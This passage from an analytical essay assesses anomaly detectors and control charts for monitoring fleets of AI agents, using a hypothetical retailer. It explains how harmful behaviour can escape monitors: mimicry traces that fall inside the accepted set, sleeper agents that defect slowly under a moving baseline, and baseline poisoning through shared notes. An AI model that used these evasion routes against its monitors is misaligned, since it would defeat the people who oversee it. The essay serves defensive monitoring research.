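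Each agent then uses the score to update its trust in the other agents. It keeps two numbers for each of them, α for good conduct and β for bad, and its trust is α/(α + β). A dangerous score adds mostly to β and a safe one mostly to α. When choosing an action, the agent subtracts a penalty that grows with the threat score and shrinks with trust. Agents also periodically average their trust estimates with those of a randomly chosen agent, which Darabi and colleagues call gossip. Shen and colleagues also include shared threat information as a layer of their proposed immune system. The agents jointly retrain the program that produces the signals, using encryption to avoid revealing their data.

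This system is slow to react to bad behaviour from a colleague with a long good record. If a colleague has α = 90 and β = 10, trust in it is 0.90. One interaction with the worst possible score lowers that only to about 0.89, and the high trust also reduces the penalty for dealing with that colleague. Darabi et al. acknowledge that the trust model struggles in changing environments because evidence accumulates indefinitely, and they suggest giving old evidence less weight over time.

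The system was tested with ten language models on programming, mathematics, translation, judging texts and a cooperative cooking game. In one test, agents' messages were altered with a probability of 20%, by swapping words or inserting negations. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

| System | Loss of performance | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Darabi and colleagues' system | 4.8% | 93.4% |
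| H-MAS | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| AutoAgents | 29.1% | 12.5% |
| MAPPO | 62.1% | 0% |
| MADDPG | 65.0% | 0% |

The other four systems are ways of organising or training cooperating agents, and none was designed to find a faulty one. Beating them shows that some protection is better than very little, but not that the dendritic cell algorithm is better than, for example, a standard anomaly detector with the same signals.

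Another test placed one malicious agent in each group. The full system identified it in 94% of trials, and the agent steered the group's decisions in 1.5%. Without gossip, these figures were 73% and 15.2%. Without any record of trust, they were 18% and 65.4%. Keeping and sharing a record of trust made a large difference, but Darabi and colleagues did not test trust and gossip without the dendritic cell step, so that step's contribution is unknown. They also give no false-alarm rate and leave collusion to future work.

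In the cooking game with GPT-3.5 and o1-mini, the ordinary system's score for following the correct procedure with a faulty agent is 60% of its score without one, to two decimal places, at all six difficulty levels. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio. These scores look calculated rather than measured, which is a reason to be cautious about the other results too.

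In its training data, the system labels an interaction as anomalous if it comes before a low reward or causes a sharp fall in trust. A low reward is at least a sign of actual harm, and benchmark tasks provide rewards automatically. But trust falls because the detector gave a high threat score, so a false alarm can become training data that makes the same mistake more likely. Gossip may only spread the error to other agents, which then appear to confirm it. This resembles Pradeu and Cooper's objection that the immune system causes much of the damage it supposedly responds to.

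### Choosing damage signals for a fleet

Real work seldom comes with a reward after each step, so the retailer would have to find its own signs of damage. It could count refunds for items the warehouse never shipped, customers who return with the same complaint, payments the bank reverses, and decisions a human manager overturns. Unlike a baseline, these counts can reveal an agent that has been wrong since its first day. If customers keep winning appeals against refusals on sale items, the retailer has evidence of harm even if the refusals are normal.

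Many of these signs arrive late. A bank may reverse a payment weeks after an agent made it, and the dendritic cell algorithm would then attribute the damage to whichever agents and notes were active at the time of the reversal. To avoid this, the retailer would have to link each signal to the original refund. Even then, the warning could come only after some money had been lost, so damage signals are a poor defence against a single catastrophic act.

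Safe signals need even more care, because they can cancel a genuine warning. Customer satisfaction is a poor safe signal because a fraudster who has just received £50 for a kettle that never broke will also be satisfied. Speed is no better, since the two dozen agents that approve one another's refunds without checking also close their cases quickly.

The dendritic cell algorithm removes the need to define self, as Greensmith and colleagues note, but somebody still has to categorise the signals beforehand. In a fleet, that will normally be the operator, whose idea of damage may be narrower than its customers'. The retailer will notice money it paid out by mistake, because its accounts record the loss, but a customer whom an agent wrongly turned away may shop elsewhere and leave no signal. To catch that kind of harm, the retailer would have to look for it, for instance by having someone outside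 the refunds team review a random sample of refusals each week, including those that looked normal.

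## Harmful behaviour that looks normal

Harmful behaviour can look normal by accident, as when an agent has wrongly refused refunds since its first day, but an attacker can also try to disguise it. Premise 4 is that such a disguise cannot work for long, because an agent doing real damage must eventually do something outside its baseline.

Wagner and Soto (2002) made this idea precise in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*. Let *A* be the set of traces that a detector accepts without an alarm, and *M* the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. Undetected harm is possible exactly when some trace is in both sets (*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅). Premise 4 amounts to the claim that *A* and *M* do not overlap.

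### An example with three actions

Suppose that an agent can only look up an order (L), ask for a photograph (P) or pay a refund (R). There are 27 possible traces of three actions. The retailer's monitor has recorded three of them as normal: LPR, LLP and PLR. It accepts any trace whose neighbouring pairs all occur somewhere in these recordings. The recorded pairs are LP, PR, LL, PL and LR, so *A* contains eight traces:

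LPR, LPL, LLP, LLL, LLR, PLP, PLL, PLR

The harm in this example is a refund without a request for a photograph. *M* therefore contains the seven traces that include R but not P:

LLR, LRL, LRR, RLL, RLR, RRL, RRR

The monitor catches six of these seven. It misses LLR, which is in both sets. Even the strictest threshold would not catch LLR, because it contains no unfamiliar pairs. An operator who tolerated one unfamiliar pair per trace, to reduce false alarms, would also miss four of the other six.

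The operator could instead compare all three actions at once. The monitor would then accept only the three recorded traces, and *A* and *M* would no longer overlap. But it would flag LPL, LLL, PLP and PLL, which are harmless.

### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto applied their definition to the anomaly detector pH because it was the only such system whose source code they could obtain. Like the earlier detectors from Forrest's group, pH learns short runs of system calls. The more mismatches it has found among a program's last 128 calls, the longer it delays the next call.

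They trained it for two days on a file-transfer server handling hundreds of large downloads, then confirmed that it detected a published attack on that server.

To look for an overlap, they represented both *A* and *M* as finite-state machines, which only have to track a limited number of recent steps. A program can automatically search two such machines for a shared trace, and in their experiments this took less than a second. The search found no overlap for the original attack. They then changed the attack so that it did similar damage in a somewhat different way, and the search found a trace that produced no mismatches at all, so no alarm threshold would have helped, as with LLR.

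So a detector can catch an attack and still miss a close variant of it. The size of *M* depends on which outcomes the attacker would accept, and a test with one known attack covers only a small part of *M*.

The experiment shows that the risk exists but gives little evidence of how large it is. Wagner and Soto tested one attack on one program and never ran the altered version against a protected machine. They checked it with stide, the detector from Forrest's group that stores exact sequences. Stide is stricter than pH, so pH should accept whatever stide accepts.

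Wagner and Soto also assumed that an attacker could roughly predict the detector's record of normal behaviour by studying similar machines. The lpr databases from MIT and New Mexico differed greatly, which gives some reason to doubt this. But an attacker needs to know only part of the record, and Wagner and Soto did not measure how much protection such differences give.

Defenders can run the same search. Before installing a detector, an operator could describe the damage they most need to prevent and check whether any behaviour that causes it would get past the detector.

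### A blind spot of known size

Some harmful behaviour escapes a detector even when it isn't disguised as normal. Forrest's group had found that stide needed a window of at least six calls to detect every attack in the group's recordings, but nobody knew why. In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) explained this with what they called minimal foreign sequences. Such a sequence never occurs in the training data, but every shorter run inside it does, so a window shorter than the sequence misses it. For example, LLR is a minimal foreign sequence for the retailer, whose recordings contain LL and LR but not LLR.

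Stide cannot detect a minimal foreign sequence that is longer than its window, because every piece that fits in the window is familiar. Tan and Maxion confirmed this by planting such sequences, two to nine symbols long, in artificial data and trying windows of two to fifteen symbols. Stide detected a sequence whenever the window was at least as long as the sequence, and never otherwise.

Tan and Maxion then examined the original recordings. One run of the decode attack contained a single minimal foreign sequence, six calls long. Every other attack trace they list from the sendmail tests contained a minimal foreign sequence only two calls long. The number six therefore came from one recording. They were not sure that the attack had caused the six-call sequence, which might have been normal behaviour missing from the training data.

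An operator can therefore state exactly which sequences stide will miss, but cannot tell from normal data how long the window must be to detect future attacks. Longer windows can cause many more false alarms on real programs. Tan and Maxion thought an unnecessarily long window would only use more computing power, but their artificial test data contained no unfamiliar harmless behaviour.

They also tested a detector that estimates how probable each event is, given the events before it. It found the planted sequences with every window length because they consisted of rare pieces, and this detector reacts to rare behaviour as well as new behaviour. It might therefore also flag an agent that handled its second complaint in Welsh.

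### Inspecting the details of each call

A longer window doesn't help if an attacker keeps the usual order of calls and changes only their arguments, such as the name of the file that a program opens. Most detectors of the time ignored arguments. Wagner and Soto recommended that detectors check them and track which calls fail.

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that ignores the order of calls and looks only at arguments. For each type of call, it learns what normal arguments look like, including their length, their mix of characters and their structure. For length, it calculates the mean μ and the variance σ² of the training examples. It then gives a longer string of length *l* the score

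p(*l*) = σ² / (*l* − μ)²,

which is an upper limit on the probability of a string so far from the mean. If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 100, a name of 320 characters scores 100/300², or about 0.1%.

The detector combines the scores in a Bayesian network, a model of how the measurements depend on one another. For example, it gives less weight to the mix of characters when a string is very short. Mutz and colleagues used standard test data from 1999, which contained 25 attacks, to compare the detector with four methods that considered only which calls a program made.

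| Method | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of calls | 3 | 208 |
| Collections of calls, ignoring order | 3 | 116 |
| Distance to the nearest normal examples | 2 | 179 |
| Clusters of similar examples | 12 | 158 |
| Arguments | 0 | 39 |

The argument detector raised 15 false alarms among about 500,000 calls over five days on the research group's own e-mail server. It also caught an attack on the file-transfer server that Wagner and Soto had studied. Mutz and colleagues argued that it would also catch a disguised version of the attack, because it checks each call separately, but they did not test this. They acknowledged that an attack with normal-looking arguments could still succeed.

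The 25 attacks suited this method. All of them exploited buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory set aside for it, and such attacks often involve long, strange strings. Mutz and colleagues had also studied known attacks when choosing which features to measure. They excluded attacks that exploited an administrator's mistakes, because these leaked information through "normal" but unintended use of the system. A compromised AI agent with access to customers' records might well leak them in the same way.

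### The price of resisting mimicry

Other researchers gave detectors more information about the program. Sekar and colleagues recorded the place in the code that each system call came from. Feng and colleagues added the chain of functions that led to the call. Giffin and colleagues built their model from the program's code rather than from its past behaviour.

Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, a technical report from Carleton University, argue that these improvements had a drawback. No practical detector can observe everything a program does, so every detector accepts some harmful behaviour that looks safe in the features it records. Recording more features makes harmful and safe behaviour easier to tell apart, but it also creates many more possible combinations of features. Training covers a smaller share of these combinations, so more harmless behaviour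 looks new and causes false alarms.

A model derived from the code accepts everything the program was written to do, so it avoids these false alarms but misses attacks that misuse the program's existing features. Most of the attacks Forrest's group tested in 1996 were of this kind. Inoue and Somayaji judged that only one of the tested attacks could reasonably have used mimicry. It was also the only successful attack that a model derived from the code could reasonably have detected.

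A learned baseline can catch misuse of a feature that people rarely use. In one experiment, Somayaji and Forrest detected a backdoor in a remote-login program even though the backdoor's code had been there during training. Nobody had used it then, so its behaviour was not part of the baseline.

Inoue and Somayaji support their argument mainly with theory. They concede that false-alarm rates are hard to compare across published studies, and Somayaji had a stake in the argument because he helped design pH. Mutz and colleagues also showed that more detailed information need not cause more false alarms. Their detector accepts a new file name if it resembles the old ones, whereas a list of exact names would reject it. But this tolerance also gives an attacker some freedom to choose file names, so there is still a trade-off.

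As a remedy, Inoue and Somayaji propose combining several simple detectors that monitor different things, each adjusted to raise few false alarms. Suppose two detectors accept the sets *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, and the operator investigates whenever either raises an alarm. An attacker then needs a trace in *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, which is usually smaller than either set. But false alarms also increase, because two detectors that each flag 0.1% of harmless sessions could together flag up to 0.2%, or 4,000 a day in a fleet that runs 2 million sessions a day. Investigating only when both detectors raise an alarm reduces false alarms, but it lets the attacker use any trace in *A*<sub>1</sub> or *A*<sub>2</sub>.

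The detectors must also have different blind spots. Running stide with windows of six and ten calls would gain almost nothing, because any unfamiliar run of six calls makes the ten-call window around it unfamiliar too. Tan and Maxion (2005) pointed out in *The Effects of Algorithmic Diversity on Anomaly Detector Performance* that people assumed combining detectors improved coverage, although no study had measured the effect.

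### Comparing two different programs

A detector can also use a different *A* for each request. In *Beyond Output Voting*, Gao, Reiter and Song (2009) gave the same requests to two different web servers and compared their system calls. A statistical model learned which calls tend to occur together when both servers are doing the same task. A very improbable combination was a sign that an attacker had taken over one of the servers. Even a common sequence of calls could raise an alarm if it did not fit what the other server was doing, so to avoid detection an attacker had to imitate the right behaviour for that request.

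Gao and colleagues estimated the best mimicry attack against their system and set the threshold low enough to detect it. With this setting, the system raised only three false alarms in over two million recorded requests to one web server, but 14 in 39,000 events from a game server, a much higher rate. The protection roughly halved the number of requests the web server could handle. The comparison also ignored arguments.

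The method works only if an attack affects the two programs differently. Gao, Reiter and Song (2006) explained that the attacks they considered would corrupt identical copies in the same way. Comparing the retailer's 500 identical agents with one another would therefore miss any attack that worked on all of them.

The retailer could instead give each conversation to a second agent, built on a different model and unable to pay refunds. If the first agent approved a refund that the second would have refused, the system could hold the payment. Two language models would probably disagree about harmless cases more often than two web servers do. The second agent should not read the shared notes, because the fraudster's line about a special code could then mislead both agents.

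### Agents that may do many things

For a general-purpose AI assistant, *A* has to be very large, because on an ordinary day users might ask it to send documents to people it has never contacted, delete old folders or run unfamiliar code. A detector that accepts this work will also accept many harmful acts, because they use the same permitted tools in the same ways.

*M* is also much harder to define for an agent than it was for Wagner and Soto. The operating system determines what a system call does, so they could describe the damage as a set of call sequences. The effect of an agent's e-mail depends on who reads it and whether it is true. An operator therefore can't run Wagner and Soto's search on an assistant and conclude that no harmful trace would go undetected.

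In some cases, the harmful trace and the harmless one are identical. Suppose two customers each report a broken kettle and send similar photographs, but one broke theirs on purpose. In both cases, the agent looks up the order, asks for a photograph and refunds £50. Any detector that accepts the honest customer's refund must accept the other one too, however many details of the trace it inspects. The retailer would need information from outside the trace, such as an engineer's examination of the returned kettles.

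Zavrak's results fit this reasoning. The classifier that caught only 37% of the attacks on tools' inputs caught 87% of attacks that also changed what the tools returned. A single altered value, such as a different file path, can fall within normal variation. On a second dataset, with about 1,000 sessions and more than 2,000 tools, the best classifier's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.975 on the main dataset, which has 34 tools. The second dataset also has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, so the number of tools may not be the main reason for the difference.

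Newer models may make the problem worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule, although an agent that has to look normal may be able to do less damage. Suppose each of the retailer's agents pays an average of four refunds a day, and a compromised one adds a £50 refund for an accomplice each day. If refunds arise independently, an honest agent's daily number has a standard deviation of about two, so five in a day is unremarkable. Over 64 days, an honest agent pays about 256 refunds, with a standard deviation of 16, while the compromised agent pays about 320. Even among 500 honest agents, one would rarely reach that total by chance. The retailer could therefore identify the compromised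 agent after losing about £3,200.

If all 500 agents did the same, the fleet's daily total would rise from about 2,000 refunds to 2,500. The normal standard deviation of that total is only about 45, so the retailer could notice on the first day, after losing £25,000. Real refunds come in clusters, so detection would probably take longer in both cases. The calculation also assumes a fixed baseline. An adaptive baseline might rise to include the extra refunds.

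Totals do not help detect a single harmful act, such as sending a customer's records to a stranger. The retailer's monitor might still catch that, because its agents normally need to write only to customers and colleagues. A general-purpose assistant routinely e-mails new addresses, so a new recipient would not stand out.

The retailer can also make some harmful acts impossible, so no detector has to recognise them. If its payment system sent refunds only to the card used for the order, a compromised agent could not redirect them to a fraudster's account. But customers who had since closed that card would have to wait for a person to help them.

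## Drift, and baselines that move

Refund totals can expose a compromised agent only if the extra refunds have not already shifted the baseline. Premise 5 is that normal behaviour stays the same, or that operators can safely relearn it when it changes.

### Why behaviour changes without an attack

| Source of change | Example at the retailer | What might identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful learning | Agents note that one courier's tracking page runs a day late, and stop refunding parcels that are about to arrive | Fewer mistaken refunds, with no rise in complaints |
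| A changed environment | A kettle recall brings in hundreds of unusual claims | Customers' requests change before the agents' actions do |
| A replaced model | The supplier of the language model swaps in a cheaper one | All agents change on the same day, even in tasks that don't involve the notes |
| Gradual deterioration | The shared notes fill with outdated entries, and agents miss the useful ones | Results get worse although nobody has changed anything |

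The retailer would want to update its baseline after the first two, decide whether to accept the third, and repair the fourth. An anomaly detector can't tell these cases apart on its own, because the clues in the last column concern results, customers and dates, and a record of how agents usually act may contain none of them.

### Drift in long-running agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how far agents depart from the goal in their instructions. Over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agents either faced competing goals or first pursued another goal as a means to an end. All of them drifted more when they had to adapt over a long time and were pushed towards another goal. They also became more prone to repeating patterns as the context grew, which may partly explain the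 drift.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Even capable models could fail catastrophically in its runs of over 20 million tokens. Both tests date from the first half of 2025, so newer models may do better.

Rath proposes a drift index that combines 12 measures, such as the order of tool calls, the length of answers and how often a person has to step in. The index compares these with an agent's first 20 interactions. Most of the measures register any change, harmful or not, so an agent that learns something useful at its thirtieth interaction will look less stable.

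At least one case of drift in real use is well documented. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes, none of which altered the language model. On 4 March, the company lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added an instruction that limited the length of the agent's replies.

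Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing before broader tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. A monitor with a baseline of tool-call order could detect a shift like that. But the audit covered only one bad period, so we can't use it to estimate how often a monitor running all year would flag similar shifts that didn't indicate a problem.

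Some deterioration is easier to catch without a baseline. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on months of using a coding agent, describes "silent memory death", in which part of the memory system stops working while everyone still trusts it. The paper recommends the regular health checks that engineers use for other infrastructure. The retailer could store a test note and have a program look it up every hour.

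### Recognising a replaced model

An operator that rents a model can't assume the model stays the same. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the published version.

Comparing answers word for word is not a useful test for drift, because answers vary even without it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that every answer to a repeated prompt could be different at a moderate randomness setting. At the lowest setting, as few as 9% of answers were distinct.

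Statistical tests can be far more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and averages the log probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. It detects a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But it only works if the provider discloses those probabilities, and many return only text.

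A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one test of returned text did no better than chance when 20% of requests went to a substitute model, and that differences in the software running the model could cause false results.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this situation. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates the surprise of each response, meaning how improbable the response is under that model. Harmless choices by the provider, such as a different setting for randomness, tend to shift the surprise of the whole batch, so the auditor adjusts one setting, the temperature, until the average standardised surprise is as close to zero as possible. It then counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The test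 raises an alarm if there are more of these than honest configurations normally produce.

The researchers tested it on 26 apparently honest services and six substitute models. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any honest service. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it at 10% substitution and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it can't be used for models that their makers keep private.

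*API-TAIL* can tolerate harmless changes because its designers could list many of them in advance and generate examples of each, but nobody could list everything useful that 500 agents might learn.

### Placing agents by their answers

Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a general way to measure change when an operator can see only an agent's answers. It extends *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024), which represented language models as points, to agents that change over time:

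1. At each date, every agent answers the same questions several times.
2. A program converts each answer into an embedding and averages the repeats. Each agent then has a table of numbers for that date, with one row per question.
3. The program measures the distance between every two tables, including tables for the same agent at different dates.
4. A technique called multidimensional scaling places each table as a point in a space of few dimensions, keeping the distances as accurate as it can.

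Agents that give similar answers lie close together, and an agent moves when its answers change. To test whether a move is larger than random variation would produce, the program repeatedly shuffles the agent's answers between two dates and recalculates the distance.

Bridgeford and Helm tried this on 99 imitation members of the US Congress. All used the same language model, and each drew on one real member's tweets up to a given date. The imitations answered 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate), 25 times per question, at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024. On public health, the size of the changes was significantly related to how close they were to the first years of COVID-19 (p = 0.014). The relationship was weaker and not significant for politics (p = 0.11), and absent for sweets (p = 0.96).

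The questions about sweets are a good control because a shift in those answers suggests a general change in style. But the agents changed on all three topics, so the test can detect a change that nobody needs to act on. It also raised false alarms in 5% to 10% of simulated cases, against a target of 5%.

### Control charts for a group of agents

A test that compares agents at two dates will report ordinary learning as a change. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead follow a whole group of agents step by step. They place the agents as points, as before, then measure the distance between the clouds of points for every pair of steps. A second round of scaling gives each step *t* a position, φ(*t*), which in their experiments is a single number.

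They monitor this number with a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ over a reference period, and raises an alarm if the newest value falls outside

μ − *k*σ to μ + *k*σ.

With *k* = 3 and normally distributed noise, chance alone sets off an alarm about once in 370 steps.

Helm and colleagues simulated five agents, each with GPT-4o mini as its language model and a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers, and the answer to each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent started with the answers to a different fifth of the questions and received updates only to those answers. At each step, it chose another agent, asked it five questions and could store the replies.

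Agents that kept their first answer to a question fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Those that stored new answers and favoured recent ones did much better, so in this environment the group had to keep changing to learn usefully.

With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the chart repeatedly raised alarms as the agents kept learning. A moving baseline of the latest 200 steps followed the change, and φ mostly stayed within the limits.

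### Fast and slow defection

Helm and colleagues then made one of the five a sleeper agent. From step 400 it sometimes answered other agents with a set phrase instead of the real answer, with a probability that rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, φ jumped outside the limits for both *k* = 2 and *k* = 3. When it took 800 steps, φ drifted upwards, but the limits moved with it, so it mostly stayed inside them. The honest agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack but was permanently lower after the slow one.

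They repeated the test 100 times each with no attack, an attack that built up over 100 steps, and one that built up over 800. At every limit they tried, the slow attack caused fewer alarms than the fast one, and at *k* = 5 it was nearly indistinguishable from no attack. To save money, they replaced the language model in these runs with a simple program that looked up stored answers, which behaved much like the real agents in a side-by-side comparison.

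An appendix extends the simple program to networks of up to 100,000 agents, with a rise over 1,600 steps. Some results for the largest network were:

| Questions | Sleeper agents | Average contacts per agent | Honest agents that stored the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | Any number tested | 100% |
| 500 | 10 | 9 | 1% |
| 500 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 500 | 100 | 999 | 57% |

In the last case, sleepers made up 0.1% of the agents, and the monitor raised no more alarms than in matching runs without them. But the single sleeper in the first row raised the alarm rate by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 in networks of 1,000 agents or more.

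These percentages overstate the damage because they count any agent that has stored the phrase even once. A text search would easily find the phrase. A false but plausible answer would be harder to find, though the simulations don't show how readily agents would pass one on. Helm and colleagues calculated the positions from the whole run, so a live monitor, which wouldn't have the later steps, would need another way to place new observations.

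### Why moving limits can miss a steady decline

This example is not from Helm and colleagues. Suppose the share of broken-item claims in which the retailer's agents ask for a photograph falls by exactly 0.4 percentage points every day. The monitor uses the previous 200 days as its baseline, and the decline has already lasted that long.

The mean of the window equals the share 100.5 days ago, so today's share is 40.2 points below it. The standard deviation of 200 evenly spaced values is 57.9 times the daily step, or about 23.2 points. Today's share is therefore about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean, and a limit of 2 standard deviations raises no alarm, even though requests for photographs may have fallen from 95% of claims to 15% within the window.

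A faster decline doesn't change the ratio of the distance to the standard deviation, because it increases both by the same factor. For a window of *w* days, the ratio is √(3(*w* + 1)/*w*), which is close to √3 for long windows.

The monitor is more likely to catch a decline at its start, when most of the window still contains steady days. But it can miss even the start if the decline begins slowly enough. If φ has random noise with standard deviation σ and begins to drift by σ/100 per step, the newest value averages at most about 0.9 standard deviations from the moving mean. After 1,000 steps, φ has drifted by 10σ. Measured against a fixed baseline, it would have reached a limit of 3 standard deviations after about 300 steps.

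A sudden change can also be missed if nobody responds to the alarms in time. Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a lasting shift raises the alarm rate only until values from after the shift fill the window. If the retailer ignored the alarms for 200 steps, the alarm rate would return to normal with the fault still there.

### The theorem and the conjecture

Helm and colleagues' main theorem says that some attack will get past a moving baseline of any length and with any limit *k*. It has several conditions:

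- Without an attack, the monitored values are independent draws from one unchanging distribution in which extreme values are rare.
- Up to some total, the expected displacement of the group is proportional to the expected number of defections, meaning false answers from sleeper agents.
- The displacement becomes more predictable as the number of sleepers grows.
- The effect of defection on the monitored value at each step shrinks as defections become rarer.

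Let δ be any displacement below a ceiling that depends on the system, and η any acceptable probability of failure. If the attacker has at least (2σ<sub>a</sub>²/δ²) ln(2/η) sleepers, where σ<sub>a</sub> measures how unpredictable their effect is, some schedule of defections moves the group by more than δ with probability above 1 − η. At each step, the probability of an alarm stays as close to the ordinary false-alarm rate as the attacker likes.

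The proof spreads a fixed expected number of defections evenly over many windows. With more windows, each contains fewer defections, so the shift within any one window shrinks towards zero while the total displacement remains.

The first condition requires normal values to come from one unchanging distribution. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward, because normal behaviour drifted in their own simulation. If the condition did hold, the operator could use a fixed baseline instead of a moving one. The guarantee also applies to each step separately, so a long attack could still produce a small excess of alarms, which an operator might notice by counting them.

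A second theorem states that the moving baseline tolerates legitimate change but misses slow attacks, while the fixed one detects attacks that move the group far enough but also flags legitimate change. Helm and colleagues write that a legitimate shift larger than *k*σ triggers a false alarm with a probability approaching 1. That is too strong for a single step, because a shift just over the limit triggers an alarm only about half the time if the noise is normally distributed. Over repeated steps an alarm is still almost certain, so the trade-off between the baselines still holds.

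Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate change and detect every attacker. This is plausible for a monitor that sees only answers and doesn't know which are right, because an attacker could introduce false answers in the same way that new knowledge would appear. A monitor that also saw tool calls or changes to memory would have more evidence. They expect the same trade-off there, but call it an open question.

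### Keeping a second, fixed reference

The retailer could use a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and a fixed one to measure how far its agents' behaviour has changed since somebody last approved it. Legitimate learning would eventually set off the fixed baseline's alarm too. This is tolerable if each alarm leads to one review of several months of change, instead of a new investigation every day.

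A compromise is to update the baseline but never discard old data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) compares these choices for a detector that accepts anything within a fixed radius of the average of past data. The attacker keeps adding points just inside the radius, which drags the average towards the attack. The table gives the attacker's progress after *i* points, starting from a baseline of *n* points. It also gives the number of points needed to move the average by three radii when *n* = 1,000.

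| Baseline | Distance moved, in radii | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all data | At most ln(1 + *i*/*n*) | At least 19,086 |
| Keeps *n* points | *i*/*n* | 3,000 |
| Keeps *n* points, and the attacker supplies 10% of new data | At most 0.11 on average | Out of reach on average |

Keeping all the data makes the baseline harder to move, but also slower to adapt to legitimate change. The limit in the last row exists because honest data keep pulling the average back. It is ν/(1 − ν) for an attacker who supplies a share ν of the data. In tests with real web traffic and 20 attacks, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the data, depending on the attack. When they simulated one attack with a predicted requirement of 15.2%, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

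This protection depends on the honest data not moving. The retailer's agents read one another's notes, so honest agents can pick up a false belief and then help move the baseline. In Helm and colleagues' networks with 50 questions, one sleeper's phrase reached every other agent. An operator therefore can't calculate ν from the number of compromised agents alone.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect a shift too small to cross a control limit at any one step. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the standard formula for upward shifts. Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the newest value, μ<sub>0</sub> the normal mean and *a* an allowance for noise, often half a standard deviation:

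S<sub>i</sub> = max(0, S<sub>i−1</sub> + *x*<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub> − *a*)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. If the allowance is 0.5σ, the threshold is 5σ and behaviour shifts by 0.75σ, the sum grows by 0.25σ per step on average and reaches the threshold after about 20 steps. An ordinary chart with *k* = 3 would raise an alarm on only about one step in 80.

With a fixed mean, the sum also accumulates legitimate learning. With a moving mean, it would still catch the drift of σ/100 per step, because the newest value stays about 0.9 standard deviations from the mean, which is more than the allowance. If the attacker went ten times more slowly, the difference would be about 0.1, and the sum would tend to fall back to zero. The attacker would then need 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 to move behaviour by 10σ, and that delay may be enough to make an attack unprofitable.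 Helm and colleagues suggest running both kinds of chart, since a schedule that evades one may not evade the other.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also accumulates evidence, but it compares behaviour with a benchmark of how rational agents should act. Such a benchmark doesn't move with recent behaviour, but somebody has to know what it should be.

### Approving each update

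Another option is to stop the baseline from learning when something looks wrong. *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2020) delays updates to the estimates behind a control chart and reports that this significantly improves detection. *Cautious learning* (Zago and Capizzi) pauses updates when the chart suggests a possible shift, which helps most when shifts are early and small. Kloft and Laskov propose switching off updates when false alarms rise above a set rate. All three methods need some sign of trouble, so an attacker who moves slowly enough may never trigger the pause.

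The retailer could therefore require a person to approve every update. Each month, a reviewer would compare the proposed baseline with the last approved one and read conversations on which the two differ. By April, the reviewer would have seen that agents were asking for fewer photographs, even if the decline was gradual. But the reviewer could still approve a harmful habit, especially one that made customers happier.

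Comparing agents that run at the same time would give the reviewer more evidence. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic said it would introduce some changes gradually, which allows a comparison between users with and without them. The retailer could likewise keep ten agents on an approved copy of the notes and give them a random share of customers. A kettle recall would affect both groups, while a habit learned from the newer notes would appear only in the agents using them. The retailer could then compare the groups' fraud losses and complaints to judge whether the habit was useful. The ten agents would miss useful news, such as which courier was late, so the retailer would have to update their notes periodically.

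### Asking the same questions

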